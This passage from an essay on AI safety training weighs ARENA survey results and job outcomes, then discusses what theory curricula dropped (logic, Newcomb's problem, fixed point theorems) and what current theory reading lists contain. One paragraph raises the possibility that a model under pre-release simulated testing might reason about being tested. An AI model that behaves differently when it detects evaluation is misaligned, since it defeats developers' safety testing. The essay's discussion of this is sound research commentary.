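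Ratings from the start and end of a course are hard to compare because people's standards change as they learn. Suppose someone rates herself 4 in reinforcement learning at the start, discovers how much there is to know, and rates herself 7 at the end. By her new standard she may have started at 2, so the survey would show a gain of three points when she had gained five. If she had instead underrated herself at the start, the survey would overstate her gain. ARENA therefore asked participants in hindsight how accurate their first ratings had been. In the January round, about equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the May round, most thought they had been about right, a significant minority thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high. Changing standards probably don't account for most of the gains, but they could easily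 account for some.

The two most specific questions are about DQN and PPO, which Ziegler had implemented in 2018. In the May round, participants' confidence in building them rose by 4.6 points for DQN and 4.7 for PPO, compared with 3 points for reinforcement learning in general. The larger gains make sense because participants had recently studied both algorithms with teachers at hand. The gains are weaker evidence that participants could build and debug an unfamiliar algorithm on their own, which Ziegler had to show he could do to get his job.

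ARENA also asked participants how long they would have taken to learn the material alone. The average answer was 9.4 weeks in the January round and 9.6 in May, for a course that takes five weeks including the optional first one. January participants thought they would have needed about three weeks each for interpretability and reinforcement learning, which ARENA covers in one week each. These are guesses, since none of them had learned the material alone. One May participant didn't think speed was the main benefit, and wrote that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". That fits Soares's experience with *Model Theory*, when he wasted half or more of the time he had set aside.

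Average enjoyment ratings at ARENA have varied from round to round. They were 9.3 out of 10 among 28 participants in the fifth round and 8.9 among 27 in the sixth, in September 2025, though a later report gives 8.7 for the sixth. The average rose to 9.7 in January 2026 and fell to 8.8 in May. The May round had a new chapter on alignment science, but participants also stayed 40 minutes from the classroom, in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. A single score can't show how much of the drop was due to the teaching.

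ARENA has an interest in reporting good results because it depends on grants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to the programme. However, ARENA's reports also include complaints about crowding and housing, as well as unflattering information about jobs.

### Jobs after the course

At the end of the May round, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment that were due to start within four months. ARENA says all six had these offers before the course began, so the course didn't get them hired, though it may help them do those jobs better.

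Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending ARENA. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one wanted to work in a neighbouring field. In the January round, four of the 29 participants were in hiring processes, one of them as a direct result of the course. Another 24 were applying for jobs or planned to, and one already worked on alignment part-time and didn't intend to go full-time.

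So only three of these 55 people attributed a hiring process directly to ARENA. But ARENA asked on the last day, when hardly anyone could have used what they had learned to apply for a job and got an answer, so the figure doesn't show that the course is bad at helping people into jobs. A survey of the whole class a year later would be more useful. MATS has surveyed its alumni after they left, but fewer than half replied to its 2024 survey, whereas everyone who finished ARENA replied to its survey.

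Participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them also rose, from 8.3 to 8.7 in the January round and from 7.4 to 8.7 in May. ARENA had chosen them partly because they seemed likely to go into AI safety, and eight of the 26 in the May round had come from AI safety work or fellowships.

ARENA could estimate its effect better by following people it turned away. It received 571 applications for the May round and took 27 people. Those who narrowly missed a place are probably similar to those who narrowly got one. If ARENA gave both groups the same programming test before and after the course, and asked about their jobs a year later, the difference in their results would be a fairer measure of what the course adds.

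Tracking ARENA's students wouldn't show whether a newcomer should study machine learning or logic, because they all study machine learning. To find out, somebody would have to assign similar students to the two courses at random and judge their research some years later. The groups would have to be larger than an ARENA round. Suppose 60% of students on one course and 40% on the other went on to do good research. With 26 students in each group, chance alone would often produce or hide a gap of that size. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 95 students in each group. The judges would also have to agree on what good research is, which Open Philanthropy's reviewers and MIRI did not.

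## What was dropped and whether it matters

A student can now finish most AI safety courses without encountering the axioms of set theory, Löb's theorem or puzzles from decision theory. BlueDot Impact's course used to spend a week on agent foundations, but a later version left the topic out. Someone considering creating a theory course called this "quite a reasonable decision". Such research is less pressing if advanced AI is coming soon. Most participants would also gain little from the topic so early, and many would probably not see why they had to learn it.

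Those are good reasons to leave the subject out of a short introduction, but future researchers may still lose something by never studying it.

### Proof and precise questions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who does mostly theoretical work, writes in his *Study Guide* (2021) that alignment theory involves proving things, so people who want to do it must be comfortable writing proofs. Formal work also gives practice in turning a vague worry into a question that has an answer, a skill that may be harder to learn elsewhere.

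An AI's goals might stop making sense as it learns more about the world. Soares makes this vague worry precise with an example about diamonds. Suppose diamond is the only thing of value, and define it as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. An AI that models the world as a collection of atoms can count how much diamond there is. Later it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles and rebuilds its model out of protons and neutrons. If its programmers hard-coded the test for carbon, the AI may find no carbon in the new model and start searching for the missing "true carbon". The question is how to design an agent that would recognise a six-proton atom as the carbon in its original goal.

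Someone who only ran experiments could spend years improving the carbon test without noticing this problem, because it appears only when the AI changes its model of the world.

But experimenters have to be precise too, and they can meet the same problem. A linear probe that detects a fact inside a network may fail after developers retrain the network, much as the carbon test did, and experimenters can measure how often this happens. Students can also learn to write proofs without taking logic courses. Wentworth says universities often teach proof-writing in a first course on analysis, the theory behind calculus, but he considers that course mostly useless otherwise. He suggests learning proof-writing elsewhere and practising it in other technical courses. When judging fit, the Alignment Research Center likewise accepted experience of designing algorithms or proving theorems in any area.

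Some critics also doubt that precision is worth much by itself. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, wrote that he found it hard to think how experiments would be relevant to his research. A commenter replied that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a huge number of similar-looking models don't, and that only observation can tell them apart. Another commenter pointed out that Turing machines, information theory and much of Einstein's physics started from pure thought. The first commenter answered that such theories succeeded only because scientists later checked them against experiments.

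The critic's argument supports teaching theorists some experimental work, which Wentworth already does. He says hands-on experience with machine learning is useful even for theory, because current systems provide data about agents. But the argument doesn't support ending instruction in how to formalise questions, since a vague theory is even harder to test than a precise one.

### Decision theory and self-reference

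Newcomb's problem is a standard topic in decision theory courses. A player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while those who take both get an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

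The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, therefore recommends taking both, even though players who do so get $979,000 less on average.

Soares also faults the existing theories because an agent that reasoned by them would choose to leave some of its flaws unfixed, even if it could rewrite itself. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor has already studied the agent, the agent can't put money in the box by rewriting itself now, so it sees no reason to become an agent that takes only one box. It would change its behaviour only towards predictors that haven't studied it yet.

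This matters for safety testing because developers who run a copy of a model through simulated tasks before deciding whether to release it are using the copy's behavior to predict the model's choices. A researcher who has never encountered Newcomb's problem might design such a test without considering how a model would reason if it realized it was being tested. Self-trust has also become less hypothetical since 2013, because AI models now write much of the code at some of the laboratories that build their successors.

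Newcomb's problem takes a few minutes to learn, and a researcher can look it up when it becomes relevant. The same is roughly true of FairBot. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they will learn a huge amount on the job and that even top academics don't know everything about their own fields.

Wentworth takes a similar view of logic, although he recommends a great deal of study overall. When a reader urged him to add a serious course on Gödel's theorems, he replied that the core concepts are important but the full rigour has little value, because proving everything carefully is extremely tedious. His guide recommends Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on self-reference, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, but no logic textbook.

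People can learn a subject when they need it only if they notice the need. Someone who has never heard of Löb's theorem may spend weeks trying to design a system that proves all its own proofs are reliable, without suspecting a problem. But learning the main ideas well enough to avoid this mistake takes a few hours, far less than working through the twenty chapters of logic in Leike's syllabus.

### Breadth across mathematics

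Wentworth argues for studying many fields. If a field's own tools were enough to solve a problem, he says, people would already understand it, so progress has to come from other fields' tools. The first course or two in a subject teaches what its tools are for, and later courses add less. He suggests keeping a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

The main part of his guide has 25 headings, slightly more than the number of subjects on Helm's list. The headings include biology, economics, control theory and statistical mechanics. He recommends biology because evolution has produced many agents that researchers can study, and economics because it has mathematical models of agents. He thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely involve something like markets.

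In *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018), MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant gave two answers to people who asked what mathematics to study for agent foundations. He said he had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so, and he also suggested learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. He considers these answers very similar because fixed point theorems appear throughout mathematics.

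A fixed point of a function *f* is an input *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. For example, suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* that a bank will fail, and customers react to the forecast. Let *f*(*p*) be the true probability of failure once *p* is public. The forecast is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*.

If *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, an accurate forecast must exist:

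1. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1.
2. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is therefore zero or positive at *p* = 0, and zero or negative at *p* = 1.
3. A continuous function can't get from one to the other without being zero somewhere, and at that point *f*(*p*) = *p*.

This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which also covers many forecasts at once. For example, if *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, the accurate forecast is 0.4. A forecaster who started at 0 and repeatedly replaced the forecast *p* with *f*(*p*) would publish 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. Banach's theorem guarantees that this method works whenever *f* shrinks the distance between any two forecasts by at least some fixed proportion, here a half.

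Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find an accurate forecast, or which to choose if there are several. With *f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all accurate, so the forecaster could help cause a failure or prevent one and be right either way. Garrabrant notes in *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018) that there is no principled way to choose among them.

If *f* has a jump, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the bank is sure to fail when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and sure to survive when it is higher. Then every forecast is wrong. This resembles Turing's program D, which does the opposite of whatever a checker predicts. Garrabrant groups Turing's result with those of Cantor, Gödel and Löb because they all depend on applying something to its own description.

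Agent foundations researchers found a way around one version of this problem with Kakutani's theorem, an extension of Brouwer's that lets a function have a range of outputs at some points. Suppose an oracle answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program asks whether its own output will be 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, it can say yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. Kakutani's theorem shows that consistent answers exist for all such programs together. Researchers call an oracle that gives these answers a reflective oracle.

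Studying several areas of mathematics can help researchers. For example, a student who knew only logic might have stopped at the proof that no perfect checker exists, while one who also knew some topology could use Kakutani's theorem to look for a fixed point. Game theorists also use this theorem to prove that equilibria exist.

Breadth takes a long time, though. Wentworth said most of the material in his guide had taken him five or six years, starting from high school, and he doubted that anyone could cut more than a year or two from that without much better study materials. He told readers they didn't need to study all of it, but one commenter still called the list too big for anyone to cover in a reasonable time and recommended finding an established researcher who could say what a particular student needed most. Another wanted people to study one or two small topics in extreme depth,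 saying that some changes of perspective come only that way.

A first course may also teach a tool without making its limits clear. Wentworth's guide says that researchers can deduce causes from correlations if they have more than two variables, and a reader objected that this requires further assumptions. Suppose doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so that dose = severity + other factors. Each unit of the drug improves recovery by 1, and each unit of severity worsens it by 2. Recovery is then dose − 2 × severity, which equals other factors − severity. If severity and the other factors are independent and have equal variance, dose and recovery are uncorrelated. A researcher who didn't know about severity could conclude that a useful drug does nothing.

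Advisers on both sides warn against studying for too long before starting research. Soares tells readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", and to skip any textbook they dislike. 80,000 Hours says people don't need to know everything before they apply for jobs. A MIRI researcher advised anyone planning to study mathematics for two years before asking for a job to discuss the plan with somebody at MIRI first. Turner's regret about the years he spent catching up suggests these warnings are needed.

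Most of the loss of breadth came before the machine learning guides, when Soares cut most of Helm's subjects in 2014.

### Reading earlier research

In *How one uses set theory for alignment problem*, a newcomer asked for a simple explanation of what set theory and logic have to do with alignment. They had heard of Gödel's theorem but couldn't see the connection. The reply referred them to MIRI's research agenda for logical uncertainty and the Löbian obstacle, and mentioned a use of provability logic. Those are the right topics, but someone who hasn't studied logic would have trouble following the papers on them.

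People who can't read earlier work risk repeating it. For example, a researcher might propose that an AI should build only successors it can prove safe, an idea MIRI was already studying in 2013. The papers from that work explain why the simple version fails and which repairs people have tried.

Of what was lost, this ability is probably the easiest to gain later. In the discussion of Garrabrant's exercises, somebody asked how long a decent programmer who knew basic algebra and statistics would need to understand a technical MIRI paper, studying two hours a day. A reader replied that this sounded like them at the beginning of the year, and that they could now work through logical induction. This is only one case, and the reader didn't say how many hours it took. As a shortcut, Garrabrant suggests skipping the exercises, reading his discussion, learning the theorems from Wikipedia and then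 trying some of MIRI's papers. Students today can also ask a language model to explain an unfamiliar definition, though they have to check the explanation.

Few jobs require a background in mathematical logic, because theoretical research has so few junior roles, and 80,000 Hours thinks most of those are probably in academia. A student who has time to learn to read only one kind of paper will usually find experimental papers more useful. That student will then have trouble with theoretical papers, just as RAISE's students would have had trouble with papers from OpenAI.

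### What theorists study now

Vanessa Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, which uses the mathematics of learning to study agents and alignment. She published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* in 2023 after more and more people asked for one. She uses it with the MATS fellows she mentors and keeps it more or less up to date, though she says she hasn't read every book on it from cover to cover.

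| Subject | 2014 guide | Kosoy's list |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Among the basics | No entry |
| Logic | A textbook among the basics; model theory and provability logic for some research areas | No logic textbook; *Logical Induction* as bonus reading |
| Computation | Computability | Computational complexity, lambda calculus, tree automata |
| Probability | Jaynes and graphical models; Feller for one research area | Durrett's more advanced textbook; information theory |
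| Functional analysis | No entry | A textbook, especially the first four chapters |
| Category theory | Optional | Mac Lane's textbook, especially four of its parts |
| Game theory | For work on decision theory | A textbook by Karlin and Peres |
| Learning theory | No entry | Several textbooks |
| Reinforcement learning | No entry | A handbook on Markov decision processes and six papers on theory |
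| Decision theory and embedded agents | Research areas with their own reading | *Functional Decision Theory* and *Embedded Agency* |

Kosoy's list is at least as hard as the old one. It includes functional analysis, for example, which extends linear algebra to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. But the list prepares students to prove different things. Many of its papers are about regret, which is how much less reward a learner gets than somebody who knew the best strategy from the start.

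Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and another on 50%, and a player with 10,000 plays doesn't know which is which. The player tries each machine the same number of times, then sticks with the one that did better. Regret is how much less the player wins than they would by always playing the better machine. After 10 trials of each, the player chooses the wrong machine about a third of the time, and the average regret is about $330. With 300 trials of each, it falls to about $36. With 1,000, it rises to about $100 because the player spends so long on the worse machine. Regret bounds are theorems that put an upper limit on regret for a whole class of problems.

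The calculation assumes that a bad play costs only a little money. If one of the machines could end the game permanently, trying both would no longer be a sensible way to learn. A theory of safe learning has to account for irreversible mistakes, so the usual regret bounds are only a starting point.

The other large change is from computability to complexity, or from what a machine can work out eventually to what it can work out in a reasonable time. Suppose someone wants to choose some of 60 numbers so that they add up to a given total. Checking a proposed answer takes at most 59 additions, but trying every selection means checking about 10^18 of them, which would take a computer about 36 years at a billion a second. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one that stays fast as the list grows. In computability theory, the problem counts as solvable no matter how long the solution takes.

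MIRI could leave computational complexity out of its 2014 guide because it was looking for solutions that assumed unlimited computing power, but theorists who want results about agents with realistic limits need it. Wentworth also asks readers to learn to recognise computationally hard problems and prove that they are hard. The difference between checking an answer and finding one matters for supervision too, because a person may be able to check an AI's answer without being able to find it themselves.

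Some of the old questions are still studied, but with different mathematics. 80,000 Hours lists *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, as an example of theoretical safety research. Mathematicians often estimate something they can't prove by treating events as independent until they see a reason not to. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If primes were independent, a number and the number two above it would both be prime about once in 190 cases. The true figure is closer to once in 145, partly because adding two to an odd number gives another odd number. Such estimates are a form of reasoning under logical uncertainty, one of the six research areas in the 2014 guide.

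Current theory programmes also put more weight on learning. The Iliad Intensive teaches learning theory and singular learning theory alongside agent foundations, and Kosoy's bonus reading includes a textbook by Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes learning theory in its research agenda. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a model can do well on the measure used to train it and still act unsafely in a different setting, for example when the inputs change or an adversary writes the worst possible prompt. The institute wants to know how training and a learner's built-in preferences affect the learner's behaviour in new cases. MIRI raised the same question in 2016 with its example of photographs of tanks on cloudy days.

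The Alignment Research Center's 2023 criteria included neither logic nor learning theory. 80,000 Hours also mentions moving into theory after leading experimental research, a route that hardly existed in 2014.

The mathematical route has also moved away from logic, much of it towards learning theory, statistics and complexity. But some of the apparent change comes from comparing different people. Kosoy was already publishing work in this style in 2016, when MIRI's guide still started with set theory, and her list serves her own research programme. Her list also shares much with Leike's 2016 syllabus. Both recommend Durrett on probability, Hutter on ideal agents, and the standard AI textbook, and Kosoy lists Leike's doctoral thesis as bonus reading.

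Theorists haven't agreed on a replacement for logic either. Garrabrant's exercises still draw on introductory logic, set theory and computability, along with topology. Wentworth prefers applied mathematics, physics and economics, and advises students to skip the standard courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology. One comment under his guide claimed that learning theory had never produced a practically useful result, though the commenter admitted this might just be ignorance. So a student who wants to do theoretical work has to choose a research programme, or at least a mentor, before a reading list will help much.
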